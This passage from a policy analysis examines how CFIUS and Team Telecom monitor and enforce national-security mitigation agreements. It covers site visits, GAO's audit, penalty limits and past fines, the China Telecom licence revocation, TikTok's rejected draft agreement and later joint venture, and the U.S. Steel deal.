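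Even so, agencies made far fewer visits than officials wanted. Treasury officials told GAO that visits should generally happen at least once a year, but that for many agreements the Treasury managed about one every three years. The Defense Department aimed for one or two visits a year for each of its agreements but didn't have enough staff.

Commentators disagree about why visits fell by half in 2025. MLex thinks that 2024 was the unusual year. The five-year average was 47 visits, but the other four years averaged 39, so the 40 visits in 2025 would be a return to normal. The 2024 peak came after Treasury officials under President Biden had promised more inspections and expanded their team. Wiley, in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), instead sees a "less strident enforcement posture" and notes that CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025 either. The Trump administration's dislike of open-ended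 agreements would fit this view, although Costello told MLex that he expected the two administrations to differ much less in how they enforced agreements and penalised violations.

Staff shortages may also help explain the number of visits. CFIUS's annual report mentions considerable shortages during the funding gaps of 2025. It does not connect these to the number of visits, but furloughed officials can't carry out inspections. A year without long funding gaps would be a better test of the administration's intentions.

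On the visit figures alone, MLex's reading seems more likely to be right. But a return to normal is not very reassuring, because the normal level is roughly what officials called too low during GAO's audit, which ran from September 2022 to January 2024, before the peak.

The available staff figures do not show how many people were checking old deals. According to a Treasury budget table that MLex examined, the department's CFIUS programme had 88 full-time posts in fiscal year 2023 and 122 in 2024, an increase of about 39 percent. The Biden administration asked for 138 in 2025. These posts cover all of the Treasury's CFIUS work, including the review of new deals. GAO obtained estimates of the monitoring staff at each agency, but the Treasury had them removed from the public report.

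### What GAO found, and what has changed since

GAO examined the five departments that monitor most of the agreements: the Treasury, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice. All five had added monitoring staff over the years, but officials at three said they still did not have enough. Each Defense Department case officer was responsible for about 27 agreements, though the department's goal was no more than 15. The Department of Energy sometimes declined to lead agreements in its own field and left them to a department with more resources. Hiring was slow because new staff needed security clearances.

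A shortage of agency staff can weaken an agreement. The first months take the most work, because the agencies must review the officers the company nominates, the policies it writes and the outside firms it hires. Defense officials said that many agreements set a deadline for these reviews, and that an agency that misses it may lose the chance to refuse. Google's cable agreement mostly avoids this problem because it seldom treats silence as approval.

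GAO also found that the departments handled compliance plans differently. Since 2018 the law has required a plan for each agreement, which should identify the agency in charge, how and how often it will monitor the company, whether an outside firm will help, and what will happen if the company does not cooperate. The Department of Energy wrote detailed plans. The Department of Homeland Security thought the agreements and its existing guidance were enough, while Justice Department officials understood that the Treasury was keeping the plans for everyone. CFIUS now reports that every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has a plan.

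The most serious gap was in how CFIUS responds after an inspector finds a violation. The agencies that monitor a company can agree with it on a plan to fix the violation, but a fine needs the consent of every CFIUS member. The committee had published the factors it considers when it sets a fine, but it had not written down the steps for reaching a decision, how long each should take, which officials had to agree, or how to resolve a disagreement. Officials told GAO that the lack of written procedures strained their resources and delayed action against violators. They had similar trouble ending agreements that had outlived their purpose, which typically took many months.

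GAO made five recommendations, and the Treasury agreed with all of them. The Defense, Energy and Justice departments sent no comments. GAO has since marked three as implemented:

- In July 2024 the Treasury reported that it had written down the objectives of its monitoring team and set a target caseload for each member.
- By February 2025 the committee had agreed on procedures for changing and ending agreements, and had committed itself to considering every agreement for termination every two years.
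- In May 2025 the Treasury adopted a policy of holding biannual meetings with the other agencies about monitoring staff.

GAO's last published update lists the other two as open. As of April 2025, the Treasury had drafted enforcement procedures and asked the other committee members for initial comments, but the committee had not agreed on a final version. The Treasury was also still reassessing how many staff it needed, a year after GAO had criticised it for deciding to double its monitoring team based on an estimate. So the committee fixed its procedure for releasing companies from agreements before its procedure for punishing breaches. That order is awkward, though there may be an innocent reason for it, such as the greater legal difficulty of penalties.

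Record-keeping has improved too. Treasury officials told GAO that they were building a database and expected to have it running by the end of 2023. It would record each company's obligations and deadlines, the reports it had sent, notes from visits and interviews, and any violations and penalties. CFIUS now describes a committee-wide case management system for monitoring and enforcement. If the agencies use it consistently, it should help with the old problem of counting violations and let officials who take over a case see what the company did before. CFIUS has not published any results from the system.

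### What outsiders can find out

The confidentiality rules that keep CFIUS agreements secret also hide most of the evidence on whether companies obey them. Some of this secrecy is justified, because companies would be more reluctant to report their own mistakes if competitors could read the reports, and a public account of a weakness might help a spy exploit it. But outsiders have to trust the committee on compliance without being able to check much of what it says.

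The law requires the annual report to Congress to include a general assessment of how well companies comply. In the public version for 2025, the compliance section gives the number of site visits and says that many instances of noncompliance do not lead to a fine, but it does not say how many violations there were or how many companies committed them. The classified version for Congress may include more. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), a briefing for legislators, suggests several questions they might ask about the committee, but none is specifically about whether companies keep their agreements.

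Even GAO's official audit is incomplete in its public version. GAO finished a sensitive version of the report in January 2024 and released the public one in April. Before the release, the Treasury had GAO remove how many agreements each department monitored, how many dealt with data and information security, and how many letters the agencies had sent to companies about possible violations. The number of letters would have been one of the better measures of how often something goes wrong.

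CFIUS also rarely gives details of its enforcement actions (Export Compliance Daily, *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes*, 2024). Its website now briefly describes nine cases that ended in fines, but it names only one of the companies, T-Mobile, which had already disclosed its agreement.

Customers are in a particularly weak position because they may be trusting the company with their own data. In one of the unnamed cases, the company had promised to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website and twice failed to. CFIUS fined it, partly because customers might not have known who owned the business. The promise gave customers a way to learn about the owner, but CFIUS did not disclose which company had broken it.

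The committee has become more open in other respects, mainly for the benefit of investors. The chart of sample measures it published in July 2026 should help buyers and sellers anticipate its demands and negotiate around them (Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues, 2026, *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance*). In February 2026 the Treasury Department (2026) asked the public how it could streamline its reviews, and it also wanted ideas about transparency and its approach to compliance, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program*. Better guidance on what an agreement is likely to contain doesn't help outsiders find out whether a company has kept one.

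A rescued AI lab would not automatically come under these confidentiality rules, because they are part of foreign investment law. The government could therefore require the lab to publish basic facts, such as how many inspections it had and how many violations the inspectors confirmed, while keeping the details of its defences secret. Taxpayers would have a stronger claim to that information than in an ordinary CFIUS case, because they would be paying for the rescue.

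## What happens when a company breaks its agreement?

When the monitoring agencies find a violation, CFIUS can respond with anything from a letter that carries no fine to a new review that may end with the investor selling the business. The committee decides case by case, using aggravating and mitigating factors that it published in 2022. Team Telecom's main threat is to ask the FCC to revoke the company's licence.

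### From a letter to a forced sale

The mildest formal response is a Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal, or "DONT letter". The agencies use it to tell the company that it broke the rules and that they either will not seek a fine or need more information before deciding. The letter carries no fine, but CFIUS may count the violation against the company if it commits another.

CFIUS generally uses these letters for first violations that were inadvertent and limited, did not harm national security and had little potential to. It is also more lenient with companies that reported the violation themselves, fixed it quickly and cooperated.

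Some of the examples CFIUS has published sound worse than that. One company failed to keep protected information on a separate network, although its letter of assurance required this. Another transferred assets to a company that certain foreign persons controlled, in violation of a CFIUS order. A third failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. Mitigation agreements exist to prevent these kinds of failure. A fourth company simply missed a mandatory filing.

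CFIUS says the circumstances justified a letter in each case but does not describe them, so the person with unauthorised access could have been an American employee whose paperwork was late or an engineer at the foreign parent. That difference would matter a great deal if the intellectual property were an AI lab's weights.

CFIUS can also negotiate a remediation plan, in which the company agrees to specific fixes, and can fine the company if it breaks the plan. The committee may also require a company to file its covered transactions for up to five years, even when filing would normally be voluntary. This burdens a fund that regularly buys American companies but hardly affects a company that plans no more deals.

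Another option is an injunction, a court order that requires a company to do something or stop doing it. For model weights, this might be more useful than a fine because a judge could stop a transfer before it happened, if officials heard about it in time. CFIUS does not mention an injunction in any of the enforcement cases it has published.

The nearest recent example is a lawsuit to enforce a presidential order rather than a mitigation agreement. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American supplier of video communications equipment, in 2020, and neither company filed with CFIUS. In July 2025 the President ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter. *Unsheathing Its Sword*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the government sued in February 2026 to enforce the order. So even a direct presidential order may not produce a sale within six months.

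The most drastic step CFIUS can take is to revoke the safe harbor and review the deal again. Under the statute, the monitoring agency must first certify that the breach was material, and CFIUS must find that no other remedy is adequate. The new review can lead to tougher conditions or to a referral to the President, who can order the investor to divest. The investor can also agree to sell in a settlement with CFIUS, without an order from the President.

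### How large a fine can be

The statute sets no upper limit on fines for breaking an agreement, but the Treasury's regulations set one that depends on when the agreement was made. The current limits come from a November 2024 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Penalty Provisions, Provision of Information, Negotiation of Mitigation Agreements, and Other Procedures* (2024).

| Date of the agreement | What CFIUS can fine | Maximum fine per violation |
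|---|---|---|
| Before 11 October 2018 | Breach of a material provision, if intentional or grossly negligent | $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| 11 October 2018 to 25 December 2024 | Breach of a material provision | The same |
| From 26 December 2024 | Breach of a material provision | The greatest of four amounts: $5 million; the value of the transaction; the value of the violator's interest in the US business at the time of the transaction; the value of that interest at the time of the violation |

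Suppose an investor pays $50 million for a stake in a technology company, and the stake is worth $400 million by the time the investor breaks the agreement. The maximum fine for each violation is $50 million if the agreement dates from 2023 and $400 million if it dates from 2025. If the stake has instead become worthless, the maximum is $50 million in both cases. The new formula therefore matters most for companies that grow quickly, as AI companies often have.

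The change also affects very small deals. An investor who paid $1 million could previously be liable for at most $1 million per violation, and the maximum is now $5 million. The Treasury gave this as one of its reasons for the change, along with the fact that the $250,000 figure was more than 15 years old. One commenter objected that most breaches come from human error or misunderstanding the terms. The Treasury answered that a violation would still not necessarily lead to a fine.

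The rule also raised the maximum penalty for a false statement, from $250,000 to $5 million. The penalty now covers false or incomplete answers to the agencies' written questions about compliance, if the agencies set a deadline and warned that the penalty applied. Since the government learns about most violations from the companies themselves, these changes may prove as important as the higher fines for the violations.

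When CFIUS intends to fine a company, it sends a notice. The company has 20 business days to ask the committee to reconsider, and the committee then has another 20 to make a final decision, although either period can be longer. The two sides can settle at any time before the final decision, and most published cases from 2023 and 2024 seem to have ended this way.

Few companies face the new maximum so far, because agreements keep the limits that applied when the parties signed them. CFIUS's yearly totals imply that at least 219 of the 234 agreements active at the end of 2025 were signed before that year, and almost all of those must fall under the old limits.

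The formula would be hard to apply to a rescue. A government loan to an American lab involves no CFIUS filing and no foreign stake to value, and the shares of a nearly insolvent lab may be worth very little. Officials would have to write a different penalty scale into the agreement, and they might also be unwilling to fine a company they had just saved.

### What CFIUS has fined companies for

CFIUS has published nine fines, all from 2018 to 2024.

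| Year | Fine | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeated breaches of an agreement, including missing security policies and inadequate reports |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data under an interim order |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Failure to complete a required divestiture on time |
| 2023 | $200,000 | The same, at another company |
| 2023 | $990,000 | Failure, on two occasions, to keep a notice of foreign ownership on a website |
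| 2024 | $1.25 million | Five false statements in a filing, including forged documents and signatures |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Removal of all the independent directors, which left the security director's post empty |
| 2024 | $18 million, plus a divestiture | Failure to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile's failure to prevent unauthorised access to data and to report some of it promptly |

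The five fines before 2024 totaled about $3 million. The four from 2024 totaled $87.75 million, which the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* rounds to nearly $88 million.

For a long time CFIUS rarely used fines. In 2018 it imposed a $1 million fine for breach of an agreement signed in 2016. The law firm Davis Polk's *CFIUS Imposes $1 Million Civil Monetary Penalty for Breach of Mitigation Agreement* noted that the committee had traditionally preferred to change a company's behaviour and have outsiders verify it. According to the law firm White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments*, the committee fined nobody from February 2020, when new regulations took effect, until 2023. By then it had published its penalty guidelines.

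The two smallest fines involved companies whose foreign owners missed a deadline to sell their interests. In both cases CFIUS found repeated violations of other provisions, a long period without serious efforts to sell, and no timely warning that the deadline would be missed. It was lenient partly because the COVID pandemic had made selling difficult, and in one case because the company was small and unsophisticated. Still, an owner who expected a better price next year might be willing to pay a $100,000 or $200,000 fine to wait.

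The fine for the missing website notice was far larger than the fine for either late sale. CFIUS listed several aggravating factors: the violations went on for some time, managers were involved, nobody disclosed them voluntarily, and the company had no compliance procedures or training. The company cooperated with the investigation, however. The difference in the fines may also reflect the value of the transactions, which CFIUS did not publish. Still, the difference is odd, because a late divestiture leaves an investor in a position that the government has already judged unsafe.

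### The large fines of 2024

T-Mobile, the American mobile phone company, signed its agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint, which left the combined company with foreign owners. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data. CFIUS also found that the company reported some incidents late, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit any harm. It concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

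T-Mobile gave a quite different account, saying that technical problems had affected a few information requests from law enforcement agencies, that it had reported the issue, and that there had been no data breach (Bloomberg, 2024). Outsiders can't judge which account is fairer because neither side has published the details.

T-Mobile's $60 million fine was the largest in CFIUS's history, but the company could easily afford it. News reports usually valued the merger at about $26 billion, so the fine was roughly 0.2 percent of the deal. The maximum for a single violation of a 2018 agreement was the value of the transaction, so CFIUS could in theory have imposed a fine more than 400 times as large, though nobody would expect the maximum for problems with a limited set of data. Being the first company that CFIUS had ever named may have bothered T-Mobile more than the fine did.

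The case was also slow. CFIUS sent its first penalty notice in 2023, about two years after the violations ended, and settled in 2024.

In the $8.5 million case, the majority shareholders organised the removal of all the company's independent directors. That left the company without a security director, and the board's security committee stopped functioning, so nobody on the board was doing the oversight that the agreement required. The settlement also ended an investigation into whether the company had broken the agreement by transferring intellectual property to third parties.

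CFIUS held the company responsible for this breach, although the company's majority shareholders had organised it. If the fine came out of the company's funds, the minority shareholders bore part of the cost. Under a proxy agreement the owner gives up its votes, which would have made the breach much harder to organise. Where the owners keep their votes, it would make sense for an agreement to bind them as well as the company, and to require the government's consent before they dismiss a security director.

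In the $18 million case, a foreign company was buying assets from an American business. The parties had agreed to put certain sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when the deal closed, but they failed to make sure this happened. CFIUS found that the buyer could therefore have gained access to those assets.

The buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary that held the assets. CFIUS could waive parts of the fine once the buyer had done so and the parties had completed other remedial steps. This seems a sensible use of a fine because it gives the buyer a reason to finish a sale quickly, which the small fines of 2023 did not. The breach also happened before the company had time to build a record of compliance, so early that site visits once a year or less would have come too late.

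The fourth case from 2024 involved false statements to CFIUS rather than a broken agreement. A foreign buyer misled the committee about where the money for a deal was coming from, and the filing contained forged documents. CFIUS rejected the filing, the parties abandoned the deal, and the committee imposed the maximum fine then available, $250,000 for each of five false statements. White & Case calculated that the maximum would have been $25 million under the new limits, which were then only proposed.

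### Whether the fines have stopped

CFIUS disclosed no fines in its report for 2025. It issued two formal findings that companies had failed to make mandatory filings, and it was still investigating other possible failures that companies had reported themselves. At the end of July 2026, its enforcement page listed no fines after 2024.

The Treasury fined the company Amidi $200,000 in July 2026, but under a different programme, which restricts certain American investments abroad. It was the first penalty under that programme, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*.

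CFIUS may still fine companies for recent violations. The T-Mobile case took about three years from the end of the violations to the settlement, so a fine for violations in 2024 or 2025 might not be published until 2027 or 2028. CFIUS also imposed no fines in 2020, 2021 or 2022, and then imposed its largest ones. But it has punished few companies, and a company deciding today how much to spend on compliance has little reason, based on that record, to expect a heavy fine for a first mistake.

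### How a company can lose its licence

China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, lost its licences partly because it had broken its promises to the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It made those promises in a 2007 letter of assurance, on which its international licences depended. The company had promised to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to American communications and records, and to tell the agencies whenever it took an action that required notice or an application to the FCC.

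The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom's Authorizations* reports that a breach of any condition in the letter was enough to justify ending the licences. Officials therefore did not have to show that a breach had caused harm. A rescue agreement could include a similar clause, such as one that lets the government stop further payments after any breach.

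In its *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021), the FCC found that China Telecom had wilfully violated two of the letter's five provisions. It also found that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications, that the company had not been candid with officials, and that further conditions would not solve these problems. It gave the company 60 days to stop its licensed services.

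China Telecom challenged the order in a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, and lost. The ruling, *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), describes both breaches. While negotiating the letter, the company had assured the government it would give notice before storing American business records abroad. In 2016 it admitted storing some there at times between May 2013 and June 2014. In March 2021 its foreign affiliates could still reach American records through a shared database, including from China. The company had also failed to tell the agencies about two FCC applications for signalling codes, which telephone networks use to exchange the messages that set up calls.

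The company argued that it had to report only "material" applications. The court rejected this because the word "material" applied to a different part of the sentence. The company also argued that its breaches were not "egregious" enough for it to lose the licences. The court disagreed, and added that the FCC did not need to find egregious misconduct. It held that the security risk and the broken promises each justified the order on their own.

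The court largely deferred to the agencies on what "all practicable measures" meant, because it considered this a matter of expert judgement. So the vague wording helped the government more than the company. This could matter for other agreements with similar language, including the one in which Google promises "practicable measures" for cybersecurity.

China Telecom had also wanted a live hearing and access to the government's evidence. The court ruled that written submissions were enough, mainly because the company did not dispute the most important facts. The court relied only on unclassified evidence, so an agency that has to protect intelligence sources can still enforce an agreement if its unclassified evidence is strong enough.

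Even so, the process took about 19 months. The agencies recommended revocation in April 2020, and the company kept its licences until the FCC issued its order in November 2021. A delay like this may be tolerable when the aim is to remove a company from a network, but a lab could copy its weights abroad in much less time.

China Telecom's breaches don't sound much worse than some of those for which CFIUS sent only a letter. The result was probably harsher because of the company's owner. The agencies' view of China had changed greatly since 2007, and the FCC might well have revoked the licences even if the company had kept every promise. The FCC also revoked the licences of another state-owned carrier, China Unicom (Americas), which had failed to dispel the FCC's security concerns. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), with one judge dissenting.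 A company with a less worrying owner can probably expect milder treatment for similar breaches, and in 2026 the FCC reached its first settlement over a broken Team Telecom agreement.

Honesty was a larger part of the case against Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet, two smaller companies in which the Chinese state held a controlling interest. Pacific Networks provided networks for businesses, and ComNet sold international calling cards. They too had promised to take all practicable measures against unauthorised access. In March 2022 the FCC ordered them to stop their American telecommunications services by 23 May, according to its later summary. The trade publication Pipeline reported that the FCC found, among other things, that they had violated a 2009 letter of assurance.

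The D.C. Circuit's *Pacific Networks Corp. and ComNet (USA) LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2023) lists several misleading answers the companies gave. The FCC had asked them to identify the senior managers of every entity that held 10 percent or more of Pacific Networks, directly or indirectly. They named only the managers of Pacific Networks' immediate parent, and their ownership chart left out the Chinese government. They also said they operated independently of their foreign affiliates, although one affiliate managed access to their American customer records. ComNet had told Senate investigators that it controlled access to all its American records, but the FCC had evidence that China could access them.

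The companies pointed out that when others had misrepresented facts, the FCC had only fined them. The court replied that those cases had not involved national security, which makes dishonesty more serious. It also accepted the FCC's reasons for refusing to try a new mitigation agreement: such an agreement does not enforce itself, the FCC cannot check everything a company does, and inspections cannot reliably detect a foreign government's secret efforts to evade the terms.

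## When has the government judged that an agreement is not enough?

Officials negotiated for about two years with ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of the video app TikTok, but like the FCC with ComNet, they doubted that inspections would catch cheating. The lawsuits that followed put the draft agreement on the public record, along with sworn statements from both sides about whether it would have worked. TikTok is a closer parallel to an AI lab than an undersea cable is, because the dispute was largely about whether outsiders can verify who controls a huge body of software and a recommendation algorithm.

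ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and relaunched TikTok in the United States the next year. CFIUS started asking about the purchase in 2019. In the summer of 2020 it told ByteDance that it had found no conditions that would resolve the risk, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell whatever supported TikTok's US operation. ByteDance sued. In February 2021 a court paused the case at both sides' request so they could negotiate, and the government did not enforce the order in the meantime.

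### TikTok's draft agreement

TikTok submitted its final draft of the agreement in August 2022. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) reproduces the text with some redactions. Under it, a new company, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would run the parts of the business that handled American users' personal data. TikTok's existing US company would own the new company and ByteDance would have to fund it, but ByteDance could not try to influence its management. The new company's three directors would all have to be US citizens with no other nationality and no past ties to ByteDance. The monitoring agencies would be treated as consenting to a nominee if they did not object within 21 days.

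Ama Adams, a CFIUS lawyer at Ropes & Gray (2023), called the government's inspection rights and the outside monitor somewhat typical, but had never seen an agreement go so far in setting up a structure with "allegiance to the United States."

The American software company Oracle would have stored the data and hosted the service. ByteDance would have continued to write the software and delivered it to secure sites where Oracle's engineers could inspect it. Oracle would have had 180 days from the new company's start date to complete the first inspection, and would then have had to check every change. Oracle would also have compiled the source code into the running program on its own systems, making it harder for ByteDance to show the inspectors one version and run another. If Oracle found code it believed was malicious, it would have had to tell the agencies before telling ByteDance.

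Updates to the phone app had to pass inspection before release, but server updates could go live first, and Oracle then had up to 30 days to inspect them. That seems a significant gap, because the recommendation algorithm runs on the servers.

The draft divided data into three classes. "Protected" data, which covered most personal information, had to stay in Oracle's US cloud. ByteDance could see it only under written protocols for purposes such as legal compliance and emergencies. ByteDance could freely receive "public" data, such as the videos people post. It could also receive "excepted" data, which included business and engineering statistics, some shopping records, and scrambled user names and phone numbers for routing traffic.

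The government could also have had the service shut down. The draft listed events after which TikTok would have to block American users within three days. These events included obstructing Oracle's inspectors, failing to fund their work, and releasing code that Oracle had not inspected. TikTok called this a "kill switch", although the draft's term was "Temporary Stop".

### Why the government refused it

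In March 2023 officials told ByteDance that the draft agreement was not enough and that they saw no solution except a sale to a trusted buyer. The agencies may have disagreed at first. A congressional letter published by the House Armed Services Committee cites a press report that the Treasury was open to the draft, while the Defense and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies wanted ByteDance to sell.

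David Newman, then a senior official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, gave the government's reasons in a declaration that later reached the U.S. Supreme Court (2024). His most basic objection was that some American data would still go to China and that ByteDance executives would still direct the US business.

Newman also argued that every agreement requires some trust, because the government cannot watch a company every day and has to rely on it to guard its own assets. He did not trust ByteDance to do this, partly because Chinese law could oblige it to help the state and keep that help secret. He also cited a Forbes report that ByteDance had fired four internal auditors in 2022 for improperly tracking journalists through their internet addresses. ByteDance had set up the new data company earlier that year. The tracking broke no agreement, since nobody had signed the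 draft, but it gave reason to doubt the company's promises.

ByteDance had told officials that the platform contained 2 billion lines of code, about 40 times as many as Microsoft's Windows. Oracle estimated that it would need three years to review them even if the code stayed the same, and ByteDance's engineers changed it regularly. Newman concluded that monitoring the agreement would take far more resources than the government and Oracle had.

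Even a perfect review of TikTok's code would not have satisfied Newman. TikTok's staff can "heat" a video, which means manually showing it to more people. They normally do this for commercial reasons, but they could use the same feature to promote a video for the Chinese government without anything being wrong with the code. Newman saw a similar problem with data. Monitors might see that data had gone to China, but not whether it went to an engineer with a legitimate reason or to someone acting for the state.

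Newman thought the kill switch would rarely help. Officials would have to learn of a threat in time to act, and most of the triggers were obvious breaches, such as never setting up the data company. ByteDance could also have contested each step. He did not expect agents of the Chinese state to fear fines.

### TikTok's answer

TikTok replied through Christopher Simkins, who had represented the Justice Department on CFIUS and now ran a cybersecurity company. He said that the figure of 2 billion lines of code covered all the servers as well as the app, and that the iPhone app had only 18.6 million. By his account, reviewers scan software automatically rather than reading every line. They also compare any open-source parts with the public originals, read selected sections by hand and test the running program in a secure environment. After that, he said, they only need to examine the changes.

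Simkins also denied that the government needed many more staff. Outside firms would do most of the monitoring, and TikTok would pay them. Even if officials distrusted ByteDance, he argued, they had given no reason to distrust Oracle, which would control the servers and could block suspicious traffic. Every heating campaign would have an identification number, so auditors could check who had approved it. He added that the United States had accepted similar boards in scores of cases despite adverse intelligence about the foreign parent.

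He also disputed Newman's account of the kill switch. He said that the agencies alone would decide whether TikTok had violated the agreement, and that he knew of no other CFIUS agreement that gave the government so strong a remedy.

Simkins was a witness for TikTok, but his answer on the volume of code is convincing, because companies do review very large programs and Oracle had accepted the 180-day deadline. His answer on heating is weaker, because an audit that shows who approved a promotion can't easily show why. The plan also relied heavily on Oracle, which TikTok would have been paying. Outsiders can't fully judge the dispute because the government blacked out long passages of Newman's declaration.

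### What the courts decided

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued that this violated the First Amendment, because the draft agreement would have protected national security with less harm to free speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024).

The judges held that the two sides disagreed about judgement rather than facts, and did not decide whether the agreement would have worked. For example, both sides accepted that Oracle would review the code but disagreed about whether this would be enough. The court said it would be "wholly inappropriate" to override the government's view after such long negotiations. It also pointed out that the kill switch would raise its own free speech problem, because it would involve officials in the daily running of a major communications platform.

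The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. ComplexDiscovery reports that it applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than the strict scrutiny the D.C. Circuit had assumed. Under this test the government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option, so the draft agreement helped TikTok even less. The justices relied on the risk to Americans' data and did not rule on whether fear of manipulated content alone would have justified the law.

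Officials can therefore refuse even a very detailed agreement without having to prove in court that it would fail. But the rulings are not good evidence that TikTok's agreement would have failed.

### What the joint venture changed

President Trump repeatedly postponed the ban, and ByteDance completed a deal on 22 January 2026. The deal created TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which handles data security and content moderation. The consortium behind it includes Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, each with 15 percent.

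| | Draft agreement of 2022 | Joint venture of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the US data company | ByteDance, through its US subsidiary | New investors 50 percent, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors 30.1 percent, ByteDance 19.9 percent |
| Board | Three directors without ties to ByteDance | Seven directors, most of them American |
| Host of the data and the algorithm | Oracle | Oracle |
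| Code inspection | Oracle, with a second firm checking its work | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Training of the algorithm | The US data company, in Oracle's cloud | The joint venture, on US user data |

Fortune (2026) identifies ownership as the key difference between the deal and TikTok's earlier proposal. According to Outlook Business, the figures in the table are the final ownership split. ByteDance's stake is just below 20 percent, the level at which the 2024 law treats a company as under a foreign adversary's control. But ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder, and TikTok's existing US companies keep the advertising and shopping businesses, as Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) notes.

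It is less clear who controls the algorithm. The joint venture retrains, tests and updates it, and Oracle's cloud houses it, but Trivium China could not determine from the announcement who owns the algorithm. The 2024 law required TikTok to cut ties with ByteDance over the algorithm, while China had insisted that it stay under Chinese control, according to Fortune (2025). If ByteDance owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, both governments could say they got what they wanted, but the joint venture might still depend on ByteDance for improvements.

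The government changed the owner but kept much of the monitoring it had considered inadequate. This makes some sense, because code review is more useful when the company's owners are not trying to defeat it. But Oracle's position is now more awkward, because it helps inspect a company it partly owns. It has a reason to look for sabotage, which could ruin its investment, but also to avoid finding anything that might get the service shut down.

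### Why U.S. Steel got an agreement

In January 2025, President Biden prohibited Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. In June, the Trump administration allowed the purchase under a national security agreement. The companies did not publish the agreement, but they described its main terms. Nippon Steel would invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. U.S. Steel would keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh, and its key managers, including the chief executive, and most of its directors would be US citizens. Other commitments covered domestic production and trade. The government also received a "golden share", which lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

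These promises are much easier to check than TikTok's. The main worry was that a foreign owner would let American steelmaking shrink, and a company can't secretly close a steel mill. Accountants can add up the investment, and the headquarters' location is public. Japan is also an ally, so officials had less reason to expect its government to order Nippon Steel to cheat.

But the mills and the buyer's nationality were the same in January, when the government blocked the deal. By June, Nippon Steel had improved its offer and a new President had taken office. Whether officials accept an agreement evidently depends on politics as well as on how easily they can verify compliance.

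### The argument over open-ended agreements

In its February *America First Investment Policy*, the White House (2025) said the administration would stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. It also said that agreements in general should consist of concrete actions that a company can complete within a specific time, rather than "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations."

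A company can sell a subsidiary, remove equipment or move a database by a set date, but keeping foreign engineers out of its network is an ongoing task. For an investor from China, the policy seems to leave officials mainly with a choice between finding a fix that can be completed quickly and refusing the deal.

Investors have good reasons to like this policy. Under TikTok's draft agreement, the company would have paid for Oracle, a code inspector, a monitor, an auditor and a cybersecurity auditor, and its annual report would have had to cover 30 items. Few agreements are so elaborate, but even a simple one can force a company to wait for permission before it changes a supplier or moves data. These burdens can continue after the risk has gone, for instance when the technology has become obsolete. CFIUS has also been slow to end old agreements, which take up time that officials could spend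 on more dangerous cases.

Some risks last as long as the foreign ownership does. As far as the court record shows, China Telecom first broke its 2007 letter of assurance in 2013, by which time a five-year letter would have expired. Even the TikTok joint venture needs someone to keep reviewing the code indefinitely, though it looks like a concrete action with a completion date.

An agreement could instead expire after a few years unless the agencies explained why they still needed it. Companies could then hope to be released, and officials could keep the terms that still mattered. The committee's reviews every two years are a weaker version of this. With automatic expiry, though, an understaffed agency might let an important agreement lapse by mistake.

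The data so far don't show that the 2025 policy began a general retreat from mitigation. CFIUS adopted mitigation for 25 notices in 2025, the same number as in 2024, and the number of active agreements fell only slightly. Site visits fell by half, but CFIUS uses those to police existing agreements.

These totals are a weak test of what the policy promised. They combine investors from friendly and hostile countries, so a sharp drop in agreements with Chinese investors might not show up in them. They also don't show how many of the new agreements have an end date, so they would look the same if the administration were writing as many agreements as before but for shorter terms.

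### When officials have trusted an agreement

Newman's declaration also describes the kind of agreement officials do accept. If a Chinese company invested in a business near a military base, CFIUS could bar Chinese citizens from the site and require a fence and a guard booth, and an outside firm could check the visitor log against camera footage. The rule is clear, and breaking it leaves evidence. If the business held sensitive information instead, CFIUS could limit access to people the government had vetted, and auditors could check the computer logs.

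The owner's motives matter as well. Newman wrote that the Pentagon signs its ownership agreements only with companies that it believes want to keep their government contracts and that would lose a lot of money by cheating. Simkins disputed this and said the government had accepted such agreements even when the owner's home country had hostile interests. If he is right, officials sometimes tolerate an untrustworthy owner as long as they can check what it does. With TikTok, they believed they could neither trust the owner nor check what it did.

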